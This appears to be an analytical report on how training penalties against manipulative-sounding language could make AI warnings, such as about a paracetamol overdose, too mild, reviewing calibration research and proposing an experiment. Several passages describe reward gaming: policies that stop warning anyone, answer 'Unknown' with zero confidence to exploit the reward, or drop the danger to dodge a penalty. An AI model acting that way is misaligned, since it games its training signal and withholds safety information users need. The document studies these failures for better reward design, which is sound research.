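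People who saw the weak, inconspicuous warning scored slightly lower on every measure than people who saw no fear appeal. The difference wasn't statistically significant and may be due to chance, but it deserves a follow-up. If it held up, a mild warning would be worse than none, perhaps because people take the mildness as a sign that somebody has judged the danger to be small.

*Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* describes how researchers have disagreed for decades about whether fear appeals are a good idea. Critics say that frightening messages provoke defensive reactions and work only in rare cases. Supporters say that they improve attitudes, intentions and behavior. Public bodies also differ, with the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in favor and the Drug Free Action Alliance against.

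Most of these experiments are also a poor match for the overdose. A vaccination campaign warns people who feel well about a remote danger, when they are busy with other things. The person who has taken too much paracetamol has asked a question and can remove most of the danger by acting within hours. A clear statement of the danger would probably make more difference to them, but these studies can't confirm that.

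### How language models put risks into words

The best current evidence suggests that language models today tend to overstate risks slightly. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) gave nine models lists of 100 risk estimates, like those a flood or cancer prediction system might produce. Each model had to choose one of seven phrases for how likely the event was, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven for how certain the prediction was, from "completely uncertain" to "completely certain".

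All nine models overstated likelihood on average, compared with the probabilities experts attach to the phrases. GPT-5.4, the strongest model, overstated it by only about one percentage point on average, and its typical error in either direction was about eight points. It also used the phrases in almost exactly the right order, scoring 0.96 out of 1. Most of the other models were off by 24 to 41 points, though nearly all of those were small models.

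But every model used only a few moderate phrases for certainty, such as "somewhat certain" and "somewhat uncertain", however widely the numbers varied. GPT-5.4 scored 0.37, and no model exceeded 0.40. This looks like the reflexive hedging that a penalty on manipulative-sounding language might produce, though nobody is known to have trained these models with one.

However, the test exaggerates the problem. Even the least certain predictions were quite precise, with a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points, compared with less than 2 for the most certain. A sensible person might call all of them "somewhat certain" and would never call any "completely uncertain". The score also fell when a model left some phrases unused. When the researchers scored the answers against the variance of the predictions instead, GPT-5.4's result rose to 0.57.

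If safety training had taught models to play down grave dangers, they might use milder probability phrases for floods, cancer and severe drug reactions than for restaurants and the northern lights. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues found that the stakes had no consistent effect on the models' calibration. But the models could only choose from fixed lists and couldn't add or omit a phrase like "go now", so the study measures only the wording of probability. The paper also cites a more worrying earlier study by Jackson and colleagues, in which models were less likely to explain a probability when the scenario was more severe or the user sounded anxious. When a model gives no estimate, the person has to make their own.

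### Mild advice and wrong advice

Some failures of medical chatbots have nothing to do with tone. If a chatbot tells someone who has overdosed to see a doctor in two days, the advice is wrong, and a more forceful tone would only make things worse. A test that compares the level of care a chatbot recommends with a doctor's recommendation will catch this error, but it will give full marks to an answer that recommends the emergency department too mildly to persuade the person to go. Neither good nor poor results on such a test therefore show whether penalizing manipulative-sounding language makes warnings too mild.

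A standard safety message such as "I am not a doctor" qualifies the assistant's authority but contains no information about the user's danger. A model that stops writing it may have become less cautious, but it has not made a warning milder. The message might even weaken the instruction "go to hospital now" if it came first.

Softer wording often leaves out content too, as the cockpit hints left out what to do. One way to test a muted warning is to check whether a reader could list the danger, the action and the deadline after reading it. If so, only the tone has changed, and the experiments on fear appeals suggest that the effect on most people will be modest. But if the warning omits any of the three, even a reader who is good at interpreting tone can't recover it.

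### The case against alarm

An assistant that frightens people can do harm in several ways, most obviously by causing needless panic. When the International Agency for Research on Cancer classified processed meat as a cause of cancer in 2015, many people were alarmed. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues attribute this largely to a failure to explain the difference between whether something can cause cancer and how much it raises the risk. The agency was highly confident about the first, and the public took that confidence to be about the second. A chatbot that confidently says "this causes cancer" can mislead people in the same way, even if the statement is true.

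Frightened people may also stop listening. *Appeal to fear in health care* describes three defensive reactions to messages that cause anxiety, which Janis and Feshbach identified in 1953. People may avoid thinking about the subject, become hostile to the person who raised it and reject the arguments, or forget the message and play down the threat. If someone who has taken an overdose is already ashamed or afraid, a dramatic answer could make them close the chat window.

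Strong language can make a true warning harder to believe. The meteorologist who praised the Katrina bulletin recalls that some people, and even some news agencies, thought it was a hoax because it was so extreme. They had presumably never seen the Weather Service write like that. The language was forceful because it was rare, but that also made the bulletin look fake, at least to people who could not quickly check its source. An assistant whose warnings are usually mild could likewise be disbelieved when it gives a strong one.

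Forceful labels lose meaning when people apply them to more cases. During Hurricane Katrina, forecasters issued 19 warnings of extreme hurricane winds under the code for tornadoes because that code reached the public fastest. Most users found the warnings valuable, but some broadcasters objected to using one code for more than one kind of threat.

These harms give a developer good reason to penalize an assistant that sounds alarmed about everything. Experienced users already ignore its warnings, so they lose nothing when the penalty makes every warning mild. Newcomers are spared nine pointless trips but miss the one that mattered. On the table's figures, this leaves newcomers slightly better off, by 0.4.

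For an assistant that already matches its language to the danger, however, users' total loss over the ten warnings is 4.6, and a penalty that made every warning sound mild would raise it to 9.6. GPT-5.4 ordered likelihood phrases almost perfectly, which suggests that capable models can now match their language to the danger, at least when they are given the numbers. The smaller models in the same test mostly did not show this ability. A crude penalty that did little harm to an earlier generation of models could therefore do considerably more harm to their successors.

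## Penalties and rewards that keep wording tied to evidence

A crude penalty on manipulative-sounding language could badly degrade a model that already matches its language to the danger. Developers can instead train the detector on examples where alarming and calm wording each appear with both true and false claims, penalize needless hedging as well as needless alarm, or reward the model for leaving readers with accurate beliefs. All of these require some way to find out which warnings are justified.

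### Matched examples for the detector

Developers can make a detector less likely to treat alarming words as a sign of manipulation by training it on examples that differ in only one way. For example, they could write a plain warning and a vivid one about paracetamol, then pair each with two versions of the user's message that differ only in the dose.

| Dose in the user's message | "You need emergency care now, even if you feel well." | "Every minute counts. Your liver could be dying while you feel fine. Get to an emergency department now!" |
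|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | Don't flag | Don't flag |
| Ordinary | Flag | Flag |

Within a row only the tone changes, so the verdict should stay the same. Within a column the answer is identical and only the facts change, so the verdict should change too. Developers need both tests. A detector that never flags anything would pass the row test, and one that sees only the answer would fail the column test however long they trained it. (A false warning can be an honest mistake, so "flag" here really means "unsupported alarm".)

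The training doesn't have to work perfectly to help. In the two-wording example, the detector flagged 60% of emphatic warnings and 10% of mild ones, so λ had to stay below 2*b* for the model to keep using emphatic warnings. If matched examples cut the emphatic rate to 20% and the mild rate stays at 10%, the limit rises to 10*b*, and the developer can set λ much less precisely without losing emphatic warnings.

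Researchers have tried similar methods on reward models, which judge quality instead of manipulation. *DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) used fixed rules to neutralize features such as formatting, length and tone in the preferred answer of each training pair. If this changed the reward model's preference a lot, the pair got less weight in training. On the hard part of the RM-Bench benchmark, where style is a poor guide to quality, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 50.0% for a model with 4 billion parameters and from 49.8% to 54.4% for one with 8 billion. Each item compares two answers, so guessing would score 50%, which means style no longer misled the smaller model but it still judged those answers no better than chance.

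When Liu and colleagues measured each pair's sensitivity only once, before training, the smaller model's accuracy on the hard part fell to 38.5%, worse than with no correction. A developer who tests a detector for tone only at the start could make the same mistake.

In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) also taught their reward model which qualities should affect its scores. A language model listed qualities that matter, such as factuality, and rewrote answers to make them better or worse on one of them. The researchers trained the reward model to prefer the better version. They also matched pairs of answers with unrelated questions, so that neither answer was useful, and trained the model to score the two equally. Average accuracy on another benchmark, RewardBench, rose by up to 5.4%, and accuracy on its safety questions by up to 13.2%.

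Ties like these need care when the subject is a warning. A manipulation detector should give the plain and vivid versions of a true warning the same score, because neither is manipulative. But a reward model for overall quality that was trained to always rate the two equally would stop rewarding urgency in emergencies.

It can also be hard to change the tone without changing the content. The word "now" sounds urgent, but it also states a deadline, so a rule that deletes it changes the advice. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their edits may sometimes remove useful information or leave the stylistic cue in place. A sensible check for warnings is whether a reader of either version could name the same danger, action and deadline.

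### A penalty in both directions

Instead of asking whether an answer is manipulative, a developer could penalize the difference between the confidence an answer conveys and the confidence the evidence supports:

penalty = λ × |conveyed confidence − supported confidence|

Emphasis then draws no penalty until it exceeds the evidence, and a needless hedge is penalized as much as an equally large exaggeration. The table applies this to the claim that the user needs emergency care now, with λ set to 1. It assumes the evidence supports 95% confidence after a dangerous dose and 2% after an ordinary one. Both these figures and the conveyed ones are invented. The last column gives the average deduction from the detector that flags 60% of emphatic answers and 10% of all others.

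| Answer | Dose | Conveyed | Supported | Two-sided penalty | Style-sensitive penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Go to an emergency department now" | Dangerous | 95% | 95% | 0 | 0.6 |
| "Go to an emergency department now" | Ordinary | 95% | 2% | 0.93 | 0.6 |
| "You may wish to consider medical advice" | Dangerous | 40% | 95% | 0.55 | 0.1 |
| "See how you feel tomorrow" | Dangerous | 10% | 95% | 0.85 | 0.1 |
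| "That dose is safe, and you don't need treatment" | Ordinary | 2% | 2% | 0 | 0.1 |

The style-sensitive penalty deducts the most from the true warning and the false one. The two-sided penalty deducts nothing from the true warning and deducts heavily from the clinic's calm but misleading advice. A second term of the same form could compare the urgency an answer conveys with the urgency of the situation.

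An answer usually makes several claims, and each needs its own score. "You will certainly die unless you go to hospital now" correctly advises going to hospital, but if the true risk of death is 10%, it overstates that risk by about 90 percentage points. If the developer averages the penalties over all claims, nine accurate statements can dilute the penalty for this exaggeration. Adding them up instead would penalize long answers more than short ones. If the developer scores only the claims an answer makes, a policy can also avoid the penalty by not mentioning the danger.

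It's better to penalize understatement and overstatement equally and let readers weigh the consequences of acting for themselves, even though understating a true warning can do about eight times as much damage as a needless alarm. Penalizing understatement eight times as heavily would bring back exaggeration whenever the judge is unsure how much confidence the evidence supports. Suppose the supported confidence is equally likely to be 60%, 75% or 90%. The policy minimizes its average penalty by conveying 75% when the weights are equal, but 90% when understatement has eight times the weight.

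Limiting the number of both hedges and certainty markers wouldn't ensure that wording matches the evidence. *ClaimDiff-RL*, the image-captioning method, sets a quota for hedges that rises with caption length and deducts more reward the further a caption exceeds it. A caption with ten hedges too many keeps a little over a third of its reward. A developer could add a similar quota for certainty markers, but a model could stay within both quotas by hedging its best-supported claims.

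### Scoring rules

Often we can find out whether a claim was true, but not what confidence the evidence supported. If the two-sided formula used the outcome instead, as 1 or 0, a policy would learn to sound certain about anything more likely than not. For a claim with a 60% chance of being true, the average penalty is 0.48 for conveying 60% confidence but only 0.4 for conveying complete certainty.

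Squaring the difference fixes this. The average penalty is then 0.24 for conveying 60% and still 0.4 for conveying certainty. The squared difference, called the Brier score, is a proper scoring rule, meaning that speakers do best on average by stating the true probability.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, combined it with a reward for being right. Their method is called reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model gives an answer and a confidence *C*, and with *Z* equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one,

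reward = *Z* − (*C* − *Z*)²

If an answer has probability *p* of being right and the model honestly states *p* as its confidence, the average reward is *p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*², so answers that are more likely to be right earn more. The first term is essential because, with the Brier term alone, an honest answer with an even chance of being right would average −0.25, while a deliberately wrong answer given with zero confidence would score 0, the maximum.

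The same reward follows from readers' decisions. Suppose acting on a warning prevents a harm of size 1 but causes a loss of *t*, so a reader acts when the stated confidence *C* is above *t*. The reader then gains 1 − *t* if the warning is true and loses *t* if it is false. For readers whose values of *t* are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average gain is *C* − *C*²/2 for a true warning and −*C*²/2 for a false one, exactly half of the reward above. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives the reward similarly, by averaging over different risk tolerances, and notes that the rule stays proper with an uneven spread as long as every tolerance has some weight. A developer who cares about medical emergencies could therefore give more weight to readers who should act on small risks, without rewarding exaggeration.

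Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 20,000 questions, some of which lacked paragraphs needed to answer them. They compared their reward with the usual one, which counts only right answers.

| Measure | Right answers only | With calibration reward |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, same kind of question | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| Calibration error (ECE), same kind | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| AUROC, same kind | 0.50 | 0.69 |
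| Calibration error (ECE), six other datasets | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| AUROC, six other datasets | 0.50 | 0.68 |

The rise in AUROC matters most here because it shows that confidence began to separate right answers from wrong ones rather than just falling overall. On unfamiliar kinds of question, though, an average error of 0.21 is still large. The model could also assign high confidence to several answers that contradicted one another. *RL-ARC* (2026), a more recent method, adds the confidence a model expresses during its reasoning to a reward of this kind.

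Small changes to such a reward can make a model less accurate. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, doubled the Brier term, which gives a deliberately wrong answer a higher average reward than an honest attempt whenever the chance of being right is below 50%. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on questions like those Damani and colleagues used. Its accuracy was 53.0% on easy questions and 9.6% on hard ones, compared with 62.7% and 21.0% after training on correctness alone. On a set of difficult mathematics problems, accuracy fell to almost zero. Models trained on such rewards sometimes answered "Unknown" with zero confidence.

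A manipulation penalty could create a similar incentive. If the penalty for a badly worded warning outweighs the reward for a good one, the policy may score best by never warning anyone. Proving that a reward is safe from this kind of gaming offers only partial protection. A model trained with one of the rewards that Tan and colleagues proved safe answered 33.1% of the easier problems in the mathematics set correctly, compared with 53.1% for the model trained on correctness alone. The proof describes the best possible policy, which training may not find.

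The researchers also designed rewards that all favor honest confidence but punish small errors in one direction more than in the other. Models trained on rewards that punished overconfidence more generally became less overconfident, as the theory predicts. By the same theory, giving more weight to readers who should act on small risks would punish slight overconfidence less than slight underconfidence, so the trained model would probably lean a little towards alarm.

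### Rewarding what readers come to believe

These rewards all score a stated number. A model could learn to write "confidence: 95%" after an answer that still sounds mild. To prevent this, a developer can score how confident the answer sounds to a reader.

*LACIE* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) used a listener model's decisions to train a speaker model. The speaker wrote ten responses to each of 10,000 trivia questions. The researchers deleted the answer from each response, leaving phrases such as "I remember reading about this in school", and had the listener decide whether to accept the response. They compared that decision with the answer key and trained the speaker to prefer responses that led the listener to accept right answers and reject wrong ones.

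The listener here detects style, since it has almost no other information. The method works because the reward depends on whether the listener's impression matches the truth, whereas a style-sensitive manipulation penalty depends only on the impression.

Five people then judged answers they didn't already know. With the original model, they accepted 31 of 37 right answers and 32 of 42 wrong ones, so its wording barely helped them tell right from wrong. After training, they accepted 30 of 37 right answers and only 17 of 41 wrong ones. The trained model hedged more when it was wrong and sounded more authoritative when it was right. It was sometimes rude, as when it added "Duh" to its correct answer about the month of the attack on Pearl Harbor.

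This test was small and used small models, but it produced the result that a good penalty should. However, the training treats the two kinds of error unequally. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues ranked a right answer that the listener rejected above a wrong answer that the listener accepted. That makes sense for trivia, but in an overdose, rejecting the right answer could be fatal.

Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, extended the idea to whole paragraphs. A reader sees the paragraph and then estimates probabilities for the possible answers to a related question. The reward is the logarithm of the probability the reader assigned to the correct answer. If the question is whether the overdose patient needs emergency care, and the answer is yes, a warning that leaves the reader 95% sure scores −0.05. A mild answer that leaves the reader at 40% scores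 −0.92, and the clinic's misleading reassurance, which leaves the reader at 10%, scores −2.30. Leaving out the danger no longer helps the policy, because the reader has to answer the question anyway.

Band and colleagues first taught a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to state its confidence, using summaries of many of its own answers. If 90% of those answers agreed on a claim, the summary conveyed about 90% confidence. They then trained the model on the logarithmic reward, with a smaller model standing in for the reader. Human readers of the resulting paragraphs made better-calibrated forecasts than readers of paragraphs from a model trained only for accuracy, and their forecasts were about as accurate or more accurate. Band and colleagues also checked that the model used a wide range of confidence levels, which a low calibration error doesn't guarantee.

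The improvement carried over to short biographies, but Band and colleagues attribute part of the rise in accuracy there to less precise claims that still counted as correct. In one biography, the model hedged on whether a racing-car designer came from Ireland or Scotland, but wrote that it was "certain" he had had a profound impact on Formula 1. A vague claim such as "Large doses may affect the body" would also do well on that kind of test. Their reward discourages vagueness only when the reader's question is specific, such as whether the patient should go to hospital tonight.

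### Choosing the hedge separately

A developer can also keep the policy's claims unchanged and adjust only the wording around them. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* describes a method that estimates the model's confidence in each assertion and converts that estimate into a hedge. The method either adds the hedge after the assertion or has another model work it into the sentence, then trains the original model to write this way. The hedges can only be as reliable as the model's own confidence, so a model that is highly confident in a false claim will still state it firmly.

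*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) rewrites each answer after the model has produced it, instead of training the model. In the most effective version, the model answers the question 20 times, and the share of answers with the most common meaning serves as the confidence estimate. The method corrects this estimate using questions with known answers. It then searches a list of hedges for phrases that readers interpret as expressing about the same confidence, and another language model rewrites the answer with them.

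The list records the average probability that three language models, standing in for readers, attach to a phrase, and how much they disagree about it. Recording the disagreement could help with an ambiguous word like "possible". With the repeated-answer estimate, calibration error fell by 45% to 59% on three sets of questions, averaged over five models. The method also did better than prompting the models to hedge. The researchers compared the three stand-in models' ratings with human ones on a separate benchmark, but no people judged whether the rewritten answers helped them.

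Rewriting could partly undo the effects of a style-sensitive penalty. If a policy hedges everything but still gives consistent answers when its confidence is high, the method can detect the consistency and restore the firm wording. It can't restore a warning that the policy has stopped giving, and it adjusts confidence but not urgency. Generating 20 answers to every question also takes a lot of compute.

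### Written rules and published tests

Developers' written rules already call for both calibration and non-manipulation, and their examples could be used to test a detector. For instance, a detector tested on the contrasting pair in OpenAI's Model Spec should accept the firm advice to a suicidal user but reject the unhedged diagnosis of dizziness.

Published evaluations tend to treat these aims separately. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) describes a "new, direct assessment of how well the model adheres to its constitution". The card has separate sections on invented facts, false premises, and suicide and self-harm, and outside groups tested the model for harmful manipulation. A section on "excessive uncertainty" covers what the model writes about its own experiences, not its claims to users about the world. No heading mentions whether the model's warnings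 get stronger as the danger increases, though some of the tests may touch on it.

Scoring manipulation and invented facts separately could hide a loss of calibration. A policy that softened every answer might score better on manipulation and no worse on invented facts. Evaluators would notice the loss only by comparing how the policy describes serious and trivial dangers.

### When the judge doesn't know the truth

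Most conversations don't come with answer keys, as trivia and mathematics questions do, so a developer who wants to penalize unwarranted emphasis needs a judge that can tell when emphasis is warranted. In *LACIE*, testers who lacked that knowledge accepted the original model's wrong answers almost as often as its right ones, because both sounded confident. A judge model that knew no more than those testers would have to rely mostly on style.

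The two-sided penalty also has a weakness when the policy is better informed than the judge. If the policy has good grounds for 95% confidence but the judge estimates that the evidence supports only 60%, the policy gets the most reward by conveying 60%. Training would then pull the policy towards the estimates of a less expert judge.

Scoring rules avoid this by using outcomes, but random errors in the recorded outcomes can also flatten a model's confidence, even if nobody penalizes its wording. Suppose the answer key is wrong 10% of the time, at random. A claim with a 95% chance of being true will match the key 86% of the time, and a claim with a 55% chance will match it 54% of the time. A model perfectly calibrated to this key would therefore narrow the gap between its strong and weak claims from 40 percentage points to 32.

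Developers can reduce these problems by giving the judge the user's message and a reliable source, such as a poisons guide. They can also build training cases where they already know the dose and the danger. If the judge still can't verify a warning, it could deduct nothing. That would protect true warnings on obscure subjects, but it would also let false ones through, and a policy might learn to manipulate on the subjects the judge is least able to check. Whether it is worse to penalize true warnings or to miss false ones depends on how common manipulation is in those conversations. A reward-model correction like the one from Fein and colleagues doesn't solve this problem, because it can only recover information already in the reward model.

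### An experiment that would test the worry

A direct test would begin with a model whose wording already reflects both evidence and severity, because a model that sounds alarmed about everything has no calibration for a penalty to damage. Researchers would train three copies on the same prompts with the same task reward: one with no manipulation penalty, one with a style-sensitive penalty, and one with a penalty from a detector trained on matched examples. They would repeat this for several values of λ and several random seeds.

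They would then give every copy a new set of cases that vary the strength of the evidence and the severity of the harm independently. Changing only the dose wouldn't be enough, because the dose affects both. Some messages could leave it unclear whether anyone had swallowed the tablets, and others could make the amount certain but change the drug. The cases should share as much vocabulary as possible.

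People who see only the answers would estimate how likely the harm is and how soon they would act. The researchers would also check whether each answer includes the danger, the action and the deadline. For each copy, they would calculate two slopes:

- how much readers' estimates of likelihood rise as the evidence gets stronger, with severity held fixed
- how much readers' sense of urgency rises with severity, with the evidence held fixed

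The slope of readers' confidence estimates against the confidence the evidence supports helps distinguish a general change in tone from a loss of information. Suppose the evidence supports 95% confidence in strong cases and 55% in weak ones, and readers estimate exactly that. The slope is then 1. If a penalty lowers the estimates to 80% and 40%, the slope is still 1 because the gap between strong and weak cases is the same. If it moves both estimates to 75%, the slope is 0 because readers no longer distinguish the two.

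If the worry is right, the style-sensitive penalty will flatten at least one slope, and the penalty based on matched examples will flatten it much less. If both penalties flatten the slopes equally, sensitivity to style isn't the main cause.

The clearest evidence against the worry would be a style-sensitive penalty that substantially reduces manipulation while leaving both slopes as steep as they were without it. For a fair test, the researchers should decide beforehand how large a drop to treat as harmless, perhaps 5%, and include enough cases to detect anything larger. More hedging on average wouldn't support the worry if the slopes stayed as steep. If the slopes became steeper, the penalty's defenders would be right that it makes a model's warnings more informative.
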